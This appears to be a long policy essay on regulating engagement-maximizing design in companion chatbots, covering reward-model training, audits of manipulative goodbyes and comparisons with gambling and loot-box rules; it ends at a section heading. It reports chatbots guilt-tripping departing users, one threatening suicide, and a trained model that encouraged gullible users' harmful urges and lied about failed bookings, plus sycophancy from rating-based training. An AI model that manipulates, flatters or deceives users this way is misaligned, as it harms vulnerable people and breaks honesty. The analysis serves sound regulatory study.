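# Regulating engagement-maximizing design in companion chatbots as a value specification problem

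## Companion chatbots, engagement and the problem of specifying values

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. Suppose someone has talked to one for an hour in the evening and types goodnight, and the chatbot replies that it will be lonely until morning. The user may find this sweet and go to sleep, or may stay another twenty minutes to console it and do the same the next night. Lawmakers in China, California and the European Union have begun to restrict chatbots whose design keeps people talking and emotionally attached, and the goodnight reply is an ordinary example of what worries them. Whether a company can build a chatbot that obeys such a rule, and whether outsiders can tell, depends on how precisely someone can state what is wrong with that reply.

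Companion chatbots commonly pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in short conversations with six companion apps. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies put some kind of emotional pressure on the user to stay. One read: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never did this, so the technology doesn't make such replies inevitable.

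### Who uses a chatbot as a companion

Many definitions of companion chatbots are based on design. In *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) describe AI companions, such as Replika and Character.AI, as chatbots designed for personalised, emotionally engaging interaction. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a French university law clinic, and BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, list four distinguishing features: memory, mirroring of the user's feelings, a human-like manner and constant availability. But a general assistant such as ChatGPT also has memory, sounds human and is always available. JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, concludes in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that the distinction between companions and other chatbots is not meaningful for policy, because the risks come from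 the language model and from design features that both kinds can share.

Usage figures support this. According to Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27% of American adult internet users had turned to general language models for social, emotional or personal purposes in the six months before May 2026. Of that group, 83% had used ChatGPT and only 8% Character.AI. The 27% is a broad measure, since it includes people who only wanted amusement. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) used narrower questions and found that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. A fifth of Elon's group had turned to AI when lonely, which is about 5% of adult internet users and close to Pew's 4% for companionship. The share is higher among young people. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows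 How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion.

### How a chatbot is made

A companion chatbot starts as a pretrained language model, a large network of adjustable numbers that engineers have trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Much of that text is fiction and personal conversation, so the model can already write what a lover might say at bedtime. But it has no fixed role and will continue almost any text in almost any voice.

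Fine-tuning narrows this down by training the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, each pairing a conversation with a reply the engineers want. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe this process in *CharacterFlywheel* for the AI characters Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They began with Llama 3.1, Meta's own pretrained model, and took it through 15 versions, collecting new conversations after each one.

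Examples of good replies only go so far, and developers usually add a reward model: a second model whose job is to score replies. To build theirs, Nie and colleagues showed annotators two replies to the same conversation and asked which was more engaging. The reward model gives each reply a number, r, and the difference between two numbers stands for the chance that an annotator would prefer one reply to the other:

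P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two replies have equal scores, the annotator would be equally likely to pick either one. If one leads by two points, the annotator would pick it about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the annotators' actual choices. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes replies, most of which no human reads. The reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the chatbot toward whatever scores well.

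The provider adds three more layers to the finished model. The first is the system prompt, a text placed before every conversation and usually hidden from the user, which gives the character's name, temperament and rules. The second is memory, which consists of notes from earlier conversations that the software feeds back to the model so that it can, for example, ask about yesterday's job interview. The third is the app itself, with its buttons, notifications and prices.

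### Four places where engagement can enter

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by session length, messages sent and the share of users who return. Engagement-maximizing design means training, instructions or interface features that a provider chooses because they raise those numbers.

Nie and colleagues state that their business goal is to raise engagement "breadth" and "depth". Breadth is the average share of days, or other set periods, on which a user engages at all. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at least once. To judge a new version, Meta typically gives it to a random 10% of users, leaves another 10% on the old one and compares the two groups after a week. Other companies have a similar incentive because, as De Freitas and colleagues point out, advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases all earn more when people stay longer.

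A target of this kind can then become part of the training signal. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the companion app Chai trained a reward model on labels drawn automatically from users' behavior, then used it to reject low-scoring candidate replies before users saw them. Meta relied mainly on its annotators because user behavior was a noisy guide. But its engineers also trained a model to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, and used those predictions to help select examples for fine-tuning.

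A user who says goodnight, reads "sleep well" and goes to sleep does not write again, but one who reads that the chatbot will be lonely quite possibly does. Taken by itself, the ten-minute signal therefore scores the considerate reply as a failure and the clinging one as a success, even if nobody at the company intends this. How training on this signal affects a chatbot's conversation in practice is an experimental question.

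A persona's instructions can produce the same behavior more directly. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, comes with a set of characters, and its website at one point exposed their system prompts. According to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*, the conspiracy theorist's prompt included the line "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate." MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quotes the instructions for Ani, a romantic character, which describe her as "codependent". A model told to play a codependent girlfriend is likely to say that it will be lonely, even if its training didn't reward saying so.

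Designers can also build engagement features into the interface, without involving the language model. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media for children, found that Grok's companions came with push notifications, relationship levels and "streaks" that unlock special clothing for the character. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five companion apps screen by screen. In one of them, HiWaifu, a pop-up suggests similar characters whenever the user closes a chat. Like the lonely goodnight, the pop-up encourages the user to stay, but it needs only a few lines of ordinary code.

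A regulator cannot tell from a chatbot's reply alone what caused it. "I'll be lonely" may come from a reward model that learned what keeps people typing, from one adjective in a system prompt, or from romance novels in the pretraining data. A regulator who wants to punish only deliberate engagement-seeking therefore also needs the company's records.

### From a rule to a score

Value specification means stating what a system should and should not do precisely enough to train and test it. For a chatbot, the result is usually a set of behavioral constraints, which are limits on what the model may say or do in specified situations. The things people care about, such as a user's wellbeing, can rarely be measured directly, so engineers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing itself. Irvine and colleagues, for example, call mean conversation length a proxy for how engaging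 a chatbot is.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. In its common short form, Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Conversation length may be a good proxy for enjoyment while nobody is trying to lengthen conversations. Once a chatbot is trained to lengthen them, it will learn to do so by making users feel guilty as well as by making conversations enjoyable.

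Version 12 of Meta's chatbot model is a clear example of this problem. The reward model, which served as the proxy, rated version 12's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on ordinary user conversations, while successful versions had scored between 50% and 65%. Among real users, however, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. Training had pushed the chatbot toward replies that the reward model overrated, and Nie and colleagues afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

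They could catch the error because their own logs recorded engagement, which was what they wanted to increase. A week's test was enough to show that the proxy no longer tracked it. But engagement can itself be treated as a proxy for the user's wellbeing, and the same test doesn't measure the gap between those two. If version 12 had raised engagement by making people feel guilty about going to bed, it would have counted as a success.

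A legal duty also has to be translated into something measurable. A judge could apply a statute that said "do not create dependence", as judges apply "reasonable care", but a training run requires a score for every reply, and an auditor needs a procedure that some chatbots pass and others fail. Dependence, roughly a reliance that a person cannot easily reduce and that does them harm, develops over weeks or months, while the score applies to a single message. Meta's reinforcement learning, for example, held the earlier conversation fixed and optimized only the final reply.

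Someone has to choose a proxy for dependence, and the obvious candidates are poor. A provider could forbid the chatbot from saying that it is lonely. That would prevent the goodnight reply as written, but it would miss the most common tactic in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, which was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). It would also miss the teasing "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which mentions no feeling. A cap on session length would stop a contented hobbyist three hours into a detective story, yet miss someone who needs only five minutes of reassurance but cannot sleep without it. Every attempt to regulate these products, whatever its legal form, has to address whether any set of such limits can be precise enough to train on and still be about dependence.

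### What an inspector can see

Rules on the interface avoid most of this trouble. Designers wrote the HiWaifu pop-up, and it appears each time a user closes a chat, so an inspector can check it by closing one. Rauh and colleagues used a similar method. One researcher followed a script through each app, before and after paying for a subscription, and returned after 4 and 25 hours away to check for notifications. Pairs of researchers then reviewed the recordings separately and compared their findings. In one broad category, misleading or withheld information, they logged 87 instances and had four remaining disagreements. Companies do show different screens to different users, so testing on one phone is not enough, but the number of versions is finite and the company can provide a list.

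Conversation has no such list. A language model produces its replies by sampling from probabilities, and JCOTS notes that even the developers do not know in advance what it will answer. Each reply also depends on everything before it, including the character, the memory notes and the last two hundred messages. An inspector who finds the word "codependent" in the system prompt has some useful evidence, but its absence does not show what the training rewarded. The reward model is also a large network, which inspectors can learn about only by running it.

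That leaves sampling, which requires many test conversations. In the audit, Chai put emotional pressure on the departing user in 27 of 200 farewells. At that rate, an inspector who said goodbye five times would have about an even chance of seeing no such pressure. The audit found none from Flourish, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

Still, the audit suggests that conversation can be checked. Two coders read the same replies and agreed almost every time on which ones were manipulative. An auditor could enforce a rule against pressing users to stay when they say goodbye by counting violations, provided that someone sets the number of trials and the acceptable rate. A rule against dependence would be much harder to audit this way. However many farewells the researchers collected, they could not have found out whether the apps made anyone dependent, because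 the users were simulated and could not lose sleep or friendships.

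## How training for engagement changes what a chatbot says

A company can get longer conversations without writing any instructions for how the chatbot should behave, because its logs already record which replies people answered. Chai's engineers used a simple procedure to do this.

### From chat logs to a reward model

Irvine and colleagues began with 50 million stretches of conversation from the Chai app, each ending in a reply from the chatbot. They labeled each reply using the app's log of what the user did next, so they did not have to pay for labels. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. They also tried labels based on whether the user pressed the button to regenerate a reply, and on the star ratings users gave when the app asked.

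Next they trained a reward model, built on the small language model GPT-2, to predict the label from the reply and roughly the last two hundred words of the conversation. The chatbot was GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. For each message, it generated four replies, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the user the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-N selection, does not change the chatbot's parameters. With a reward model trained on 24 million labeled replies, conversations ran about 50% longer than without one.

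GPT-J is now outdated, and the paper is clearly a draft, with an X in place of several numbers. But the method has serious successors. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight new models Meta deployed between July 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

### What optimization does to a goodnight

Reinforcement learning goes a step further than selection and changes the chatbot. It needs a brake, since a chatbot trained on reward alone would drift toward whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore charges a price for moving away from the base model, which here means the chatbot as it stood before this stage:

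maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

In this formula x is the conversation so far, y is a reply, r is the reward model's score, and π stands for the probabilities with which the trained chatbot picks its replies. E[r] is the average score of those replies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities have moved from the base model's. The price is β, and the smaller it is, the further training can go in pursuit of reward. The exact solution is:

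π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each reply's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), with Z(x) rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Real training only approximates this, but the formula is a good guide to the direction of change. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses it, with β defined as the inverse of the β here, to work out when training on human feedback makes a chatbot more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse whatever the user believes.

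Suppose the base model answers "goodnight" with a plain goodbye 90% of the time and a guilt-inducing line 10% of the time. Nobody asked for guilt, but people reply to the guilt-inducing line more often, so the reward model scores it one point higher. With β = 0.25, its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × exp(1/0.25), or about 5.46, while the plain goodbye keeps its weight of 0.9. Training therefore raises the probability of the guilt-inducing line from 10% to 5.46 / (5.46 + 0.9), or about 86%.

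The result depends heavily on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. At β = 1 the guilt-inducing reply would rise only to 23%, and at β = 0.5 to 45%. It also depends on the base model, because training multiplies the probabilities of existing replies and cannot create one that the base model never gives. A base model that used guilt in one farewell out of a thousand would end up using it in about 5%. Irvine and colleagues had fine-tuned their chatbot on novels, which contain many characters who do not want another person to leave, after finding that ordinary dialogue data made it bland.

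Best-of-N selection has much the same effect. If the reward model always ranks a guilt-tripping reply above a plain goodbye, the user sees guilt-tripping whenever at least one candidate reply contains it. If each candidate independently has a 10% chance of containing it, the user sees it 34% of the time with four candidates and 81% with sixteen.

Shapira and colleagues also point out that cautious testing can mislead developers. Under light optimization, the average score of the undesirable replies determines whether they become more common, but under heavy optimization a few very high-scoring ones can decide the outcome. Suppose nine in ten guilt-inducing lines are clumsy and score one point below a plain goodbye, while the tenth is touching and scores two points above. With light optimization (β = 5), the share of guilt-inducing lines falls from 10% to 9%, so a developer who tried a mild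 version first would see an improvement. With heavy optimization (β = 0.25), the share rises to 97%, nearly all of it the touching kind.

### Whether guilt earns the reward

All of this assumes that people answer a guilt-inducing farewell more often than a plain one. De Freitas and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then sent a farewell. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines the researchers had collected from real apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

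Users sent an average of 0.23 further messages after the neutral goodbye, 0.93 after the plea that begins "I exist solely for you", and 3.60 after the teasing promise of one more thing to say. The other three lines also raised the count. A reward model trained on whether users write back would have scored all five lines above the neutral goodbye.

In questionnaires afterwards, enjoyment explained none of the increase in replies. Curiosity explained part of the response to the teaser, and anger explained part of the response to every line. Guilt explained nothing, perhaps because participants felt they owed little to a chatbot they had met fifteen minutes earlier. When the researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, three quarters of the participants were repeating that they wanted to go, many of them politely. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol",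 which would count as a success in a log that records only whether the user replied.

These were paid strangers in a single session, and a second experiment found that the teaser worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. We can't infer much from either result about someone a year into a relationship with a chatbot. Chen and Hiniker (2026) come closer to that case in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, for which they interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed them into staying, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward unprompted. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker recruited largely through online forums, so the study cannot show how common this behavior is, but it does show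 that the pressure extends well beyond the moment when a user says goodbye.

Chat logs from heavy users provide similar evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience also predicted longer conversations. These are correlations, and people in love may simply write more. But a reward model is fitted to such correlations, so if declarations of love tend to precede long conversations in the logs, it can learn to score them highly whether or not they make conversations longer.

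None of these studies establishes what caused the apps' behavior. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of risks, treats the absence of manipulative farewells from Flourish in the audit as a sign that manipulation is a design choice. But one such app doesn't show that the other companies chose to manipulate, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behavior arose from optimization, from developers' prompts or as a side effect of fine-tuning. Chai, the one company in the audit known to have published a reward pipeline, had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them, which doesn't fit well with blaming the reward pipeline alone. However, the audit took place two years after Chai's paper, and what Chai was training on by then is not public.

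### The same behavior through user ratings

Meta and Chai set out to raise engagement. A company that aims only to please users can end up with a chatbot that behaves similarly if it trains on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated training a chatbot on user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate the replies. After each round, they retrained the chatbot on the ratings. In one setting, the simulated users told a chatbot therapist about an urge, such as taking drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them to act on the urge. Within a few rounds, the chatbot began encouraging them.

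The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users reward encouragement, and gave those users background traits that suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the therapist. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sound advice, even when the profiles did not say who was gullible.

This happens because the formula reweights responses separately for each conversation x, so anything in the conversation that reveals what kind of user is typing can change the result. In the goodnight example, if guilt earns one point more than a plain goodbye with 2% of users and one point less with the rest, then after training the 2% receive guilt in 86% of farewells and the others in 0.2%. The rate across all users falls from 10% to about 2%, so an inspector who looked only at the average would think the chatbot had improved.

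Williams and colleagues found that, with 2% of users open to manipulation, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Filtering the worst conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In another, where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed bookings, filtering stopped the lying, but the chatbot began talking users out of the trip instead.

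The users in this study were language models given instructions, and Williams and colleagues concede that these models' ratings do not represent people in general. Their argument depends only on a small minority of real users rating replies this way, which seems very likely. It is less certain that a commercial system would find that minority among millions of noisy ratings.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday night it was rewriting the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

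*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including changes to memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. The assessment doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the rest of the update. The account of the release decision is firmer, because it concerns what people at the company knew. The model did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that the model had to pass before launch, and it released the model based on the users' response. The trial gave no warning because it measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded.

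Ratings don't always favor longer conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly on predictions of which replies would draw a "Love" reaction. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the most heavily optimized version drew 28% more of these reactions than the baseline. It also began ending conversations unnecessarily, presumably because users react well to a warm goodbye. A ban on optimizing for engagement would cover what Chai and Meta did, but it could miss training on user ratings such as a thumbs-up.

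### How much the reward explains

Two studies from late 2026 cast doubt on the idea that human feedback is the main reason chatbots are agreeable. In one of them, *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy after every stage of training. In all nine comparisons, covering each model on three sycophancy benchmarks, the models were at least 92% as sycophantic before training on human preferences as after it. That stage raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the behavior was in place after pretraining and fine-tuning on example replies.

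*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), examined three large collections of human choices between replies. It found that people favored the more agreeable reply only slightly, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often when the user was right. But users of Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, favored it by 23.4 points when they had made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships. Annotators for another collection, recruited in five countries to capture diverse values, slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims. The preference for agreement seems to depend a good deal on who is choosing and what they think they are choosing for.

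Both studies measure agreement, not pressure to stay, and neither examines labels based on whether lonely people kept typing. They therefore don't refute the argument about engagement rewards, but they limit what a regulator could expect from removing such a reward. The behavior may already be in the base model, and it may also return after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found across 14 models that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A companion app's memory notes do something similar in every conversation.

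Even a well-intentioned reward can encourage flattery. The same researchers trained a small model against an automated judge whose grading instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen because they seemed likely to favor flattery. The model was about 3 points more prone to inappropriate agreement than one trained under instructions that played those values down. The effect is modest, but a company might write a phrase like "be supportive" into its rules for a companion chatbot.

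### What advertising and subscriptions reward

Advertisers pay for knowledge of an audience as well as its attention, so a company that funds its chatbot through advertising benefits from both intimate and long conversations. In the European Policy Centre paper *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, Goutbeek (2026) argues that OpenAI took on this incentive in January 2026, when it announced advertising on the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI has promised to label the advertisements and keep them separate from the replies. That promise covers the content of replies but does not remove the incentive to prolong conversations.

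Flat subscriptions create a different incentive, because each extra message uses computing power but brings in no revenue. The company instead earns money when users renew, and users who are attached to a particular chatbot renew. Goutbeek calls this attachment a form of lock-in, comparable to having all one's friends on one social network. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, users who had bonded with it protested, and the company restored it within days.

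In the farewell audit, advertising did not consistently go with the worst behavior. Three of the six apps carried advertisements. Two of them, PolyBuzz and Talkie, had the highest rates of manipulative farewells, at 59% and 57%, but the third, Chai, had a rate of only 13.5%. Replika and Character.ai, which had no advertisements at the time, fell in between. Flourish, which had no manipulative farewells, was also the only app that sold no premium extras. Six apps are too few to support firm conclusions.

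### When engagement is a sign of usefulness

People also return to products because they are good. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that it cares less about time spent than about whether users got what they came for, and that it tracks whether they return, since people come back to a useful product. Engagement also responds to qualities no one would call manipulative, such as fast replies. When Chai's engineers added one second of delay to each reply, conversations became 3% shorter.

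Chai's data offer a rough way to distinguish replies that satisfy users from replies that keep them typing. For thirty days, its engineers tested three reward models side by side on new users. One, trained to predict whether the conversation would continue, lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised the share of users still active on day 30 by 12.1%. Another, trained to predict that the user would not ask for the reply to be regenerated, lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. The margin of error on each retention figure is around 4.5 points, so the gap between them is probably real. Satisfying replies brought users back more reliably than replies that prolonged the conversation. Combining the two labels raised retention the most, by 30.3%.

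A company that wants users to return next month has some reason to avoid the crudest tactics. De Freitas and colleagues also found evidence of this in a survey experiment, in which 1,137 adults read a short farewell exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after "I exist solely for you", and 43 after the teaser. The teaser had held people longest in the live experiment but did no measurable harm to their willingness to return, so a company would not detect the tactic from retention figures.

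Retention wouldn't expose dependence either, since a user who cannot sleep without the chatbot's reassurance comes back every night. To tell that user from a contented one, an investigator needs information that engagement logs don't contain. Some of it is easy to collect, such as whether the extra messages came after the user had tried to leave, and whether the user enjoyed them. A company could also switch off a suspect behavior for a random group of users and compare them with other users. If those who get a plain goodnight leave earlier but return just as often and are just as satisfied, the extra twenty minutes added little that they valued. Effects on users' lives outside the app are harder to measure and require trials that follow users for weeks.

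## What rules on gambling, loot boxes and addictive apps control, and whether they work

Gambling regulators have dealt for decades with products that people find hard to stop using, and critics of companion chatbots often compare them to slot machines. If the comparison is sound, lawmakers could borrow gambling rules whose effects have already been measured. The comparison comes from laboratory psychology, where it has a fairly exact meaning.

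### Variable reward schedules

In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), the American psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner described experiments in which pigeons pecked a key and only some pecks produced food. The experimenters varied the rule, or schedule, for which pecks were rewarded, and each schedule produced its own pattern of behavior.

| Schedule | When a response earns a reward | Typical behavior |
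|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | After a set number of responses | A fast run, then a pause after the reward |
| Variable ratio | After an unpredictable number of responses | Fast and steady, with little pausing |
| Fixed interval | At the first response after a set time | Slow at first, faster as the time approaches |
| Variable interval | At the first response after an unpredictable time | Steady and moderate |

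On a fixed-ratio schedule that rewards every tenth peck, a pigeon tends to pause after eating because its next nine pecks will bring no food. On a variable-ratio schedule, the next peck may bring food, so no moment is a better one to stop than any other. In a simple version, every response has the same chance p of a reward, and the average wait is 1/p responses however many have already failed. If p is one in ten, a gambler who has just lost thirty times in a row (about a 4% chance) still needs ten more tries on average to win.

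Ratio schedules also reward speed, since pecking twice as fast earns about twice as much food, while on an interval schedule the extra pecks earn almost nothing. Behavior learned on a variable schedule also persists after the rewards stop. Pigeons used to unpredictable food kept pecking far longer than pigeons that had been fed after every peck.

A slot machine is close to a pure variable-ratio schedule, which rewards an action after an unpredictable number of repetitions. So is a loot box, a virtual container that video game players pay to open without knowing what is inside. An endless feed has a similar structure, because any swipe may bring up something good. It also has no last page to prompt the user to stop.

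Other app features work differently. Notifications resemble a variable-interval schedule, because messages arrive at unpredictable times and checking the phone more often does not produce more of them. Autoplay is not a reward schedule, since the next video starts without the viewer doing anything. Streaks, which count consecutive days of use, offer a predictable reward, and people keep coming back to avoid losing it. A law that defined addictive design as variable reward would cover slot machines and feeds but miss autoplay and streaks.

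Existing rules on these products fall into five kinds: numerical limits, disclosure of odds, outright bans, time limits, and defaults or off switches.

### Numerical limits: British online slots

In October 2021 Britain's Gambling Commission required each spin on an online slot to take at least 2.5 seconds. It banned autoplay and other features that speed up play or give players an illusion of control, and it banned sounds and images that celebrate a return no greater than the stake. It also required games to show the time played and the net loss. Since 2025 Britain has capped stakes at £5 a spin for adults aged 25 and over and £2 for younger adults.

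Speed and stake are sensible things to limit because they multiply directly into what a player loses:

expected loss per hour = stake × spins per hour × house edge

The house edge is the share of each stake that the game keeps on average. At 2.5 seconds a spin, a player can play 1,440 spins an hour. With a £1 stake and a 5% house edge, the player would lose £72 an hour on average, and doubling the time per spin would halve that loss.

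The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) measured the effect of the 2021 rules by comparing the six months before them with the six months after, using company data on more than 430 million sessions. The share of sessions lasting over an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%. But the number of sessions rose from 32.6 million a month to 39.2 million, so there were about 6% more long sessions. Total spins also rose slightly, from 35.6 billion to 36.5 billion. Dividing spins by sessions suggests that the average session shrank from about 180 spins to about 155.

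The rules probably helped a little, but it is hard to tell which ones did. They all took effect together, during the pandemic, and some companies had already adopted parts of them or set their own maximum stakes. The share of accounts losing more than £1,000 a month fell from 1.9% to 1.7%. The regulator had a record of every spin, but it could not tell whether fewer people had a gambling problem, because the national health survey changed its method between the two years it would have compared.

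Spin speed has no clear counterpart in a chatbot. The literal equivalent would be a minimum delay before each reply, which shortened conversations slightly when Chai's engineers tried it. But there is no formula for calculating harm from messages per hour or session length. Stake caps have a closer counterpart, because an app that sells outfits or gifts for a character could have a monthly spending limit, and its payment records would show whether it complied.

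### Disclosure of odds: Chinese loot boxes

Since May 2017, China has required game companies to publish the odds of getting each loot-box reward. *Gaming the system* (Xiao, Henderson and colleagues, 2021) examined the country's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games and found published odds for 87 (95.6%) of the 91 that sold loot boxes. Only five games showed the odds automatically on the page where the player buys the box. On company websites, the odds were usually somewhere in a chronological list of news posts. In one game, players had to ask a customer-support bot, which gave the odds if they typed "probabilities" in English but not if they typed the Chinese word.

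The law specified what companies must publish but not the format, and most chose one that few players would see. Without a law, fewer companies publish odds at all. *What are the odds* found that only 64.0% of British games with loot boxes followed the industry's own disclosure rule. South Korea replaced a similar voluntary scheme with a law in March 2024. *Better than industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Park, 2025) found that 84.4% of the games required to disclose odds were doing so in the weeks after the law took effect.

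Published odds can also be false. In January 2024 South Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined the game company Nexon ₩11.6 billion (about $8.9 million) for deliberately giving players the wrong odds in *Maple Story*. Internal company documents revealed the deception, according to Xiao and Park. Outsiders can sometimes detect such problems by sampling. Xiao and colleagues recount how players of the card game *Hearthstone* pooled records of their purchases and discovered a hidden rule that changed the odds.

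That rule was a pity timer, which raises the chance of a rare item as a player keeps buying. In the Chinese game *Arknights*, a player who opens nine boxes without a higher-rarity item always gets one in the tenth. Suppose the chance is otherwise 5% per box. The average wait would be twenty boxes without the pity timer, but is about eight with it. Disclosing only the 5% would mislead players about the game, even though the figure is accurate for most boxes. At least 60 of the 91 Chinese games with loot boxes used a pity timer, so a proper disclosure would have to state how the chance depends on the player's history.

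*Opening Pandora's Loot Box* (Xiao, Fraser and Newall, 2022) surveyed 362 Chinese loot box buyers who had seen the odds. Seeing the odds made no difference, according to 72.4% of them, while 19.3% said they bought fewer boxes and 8.3% said they bought more. The survey reached mostly young men on gaming forums, and they may not know what they would have spent without seeing the odds. If their answers are roughly right, disclosure has little effect on most buyers and leads some to buy more. Xiao and Park point out that no government tested the measure before adopting it.

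A companion app that sells random content, such as a mystery outfit or a surprise picture, could publish odds as games do. For conversation, the closest equivalent would be a published rate of some unwanted behavior, such as "this chatbot pressures users to stay in 13.5% of farewells" (Chai's figure from the farewell audit). But, as with a pity timer, the rate depends on history, which here includes everything the user has ever typed. A chatbot that manipulates only its most susceptible users would have a misleadingly low average. Judging by loot-box buyers, users choosing an app would probably ignore the figure. It would be more useful to a regulator comparing two versions of the same chatbot.

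### Outright bans: loot boxes in Belgium

In 2018 Belgium's gambling regulator concluded that paid loot boxes were already illegal under the country's gambling law and threatened to prosecute companies that sold them without a license. Xiao, in *Breaking Ban*, checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in 2022 and found that 82 still made money from randomized purchases. In Britain, which had no ban, a 2021 count found loot boxes in 77 of the top 100.

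The study measured whether loot boxes were on sale, so it cannot show whether Belgians spent less on them. Some well-known companies did withdraw theirs, which probably protected the players of those games. But Xiao argues that an unenforced ban also does harm, because it gives parents a false sense of security and games that break the law can replace those whose makers obeyed it. Determined players, probably including the biggest spenders, could easily get around companies' technical blocks. Denoo, Dupont and colleagues report in *Counterplay* that adolescents were among those who looked for ways around the ban.

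These violations were fairly easy to detect. For three out of four games in the Chinese study, forty minutes of play was enough to determine whether the game had loot boxes. But Xiao and Park explain that the Belgian regulator lacked the resources to pursue the companies. A Belgian case against Apple, whose store distributes the games, reached the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025, but the parties settled before the court could rule, according to *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*.

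In October 2026, Brazil's justice ministry asked the data protection agency to look into loot boxes in six games, including *Counter-Strike 2* and *Call of Duty* (Grandi, 2026, *Governo pede fiscalização de seis jogos eletrônicos por semelhança com bets*). The ministry complained that the games had no age checks (Souza, 2026, *Os jogos na mira do governo por sistema de recompensas*). A rule that protects only children can't work if companies can't tell which players are children.

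For companion chatbots, a ban on paid random content would be about as easy to check as Belgium's loot box ban, but someone would have to do the checking. A ban on a kind of conversation would be harder to enforce. An inspector might need hundreds of test chats to find the forbidden behavior, and a user who wanted it could run an open language model at home, without an app store or provider.

### Time limits: Chinese minors and video games

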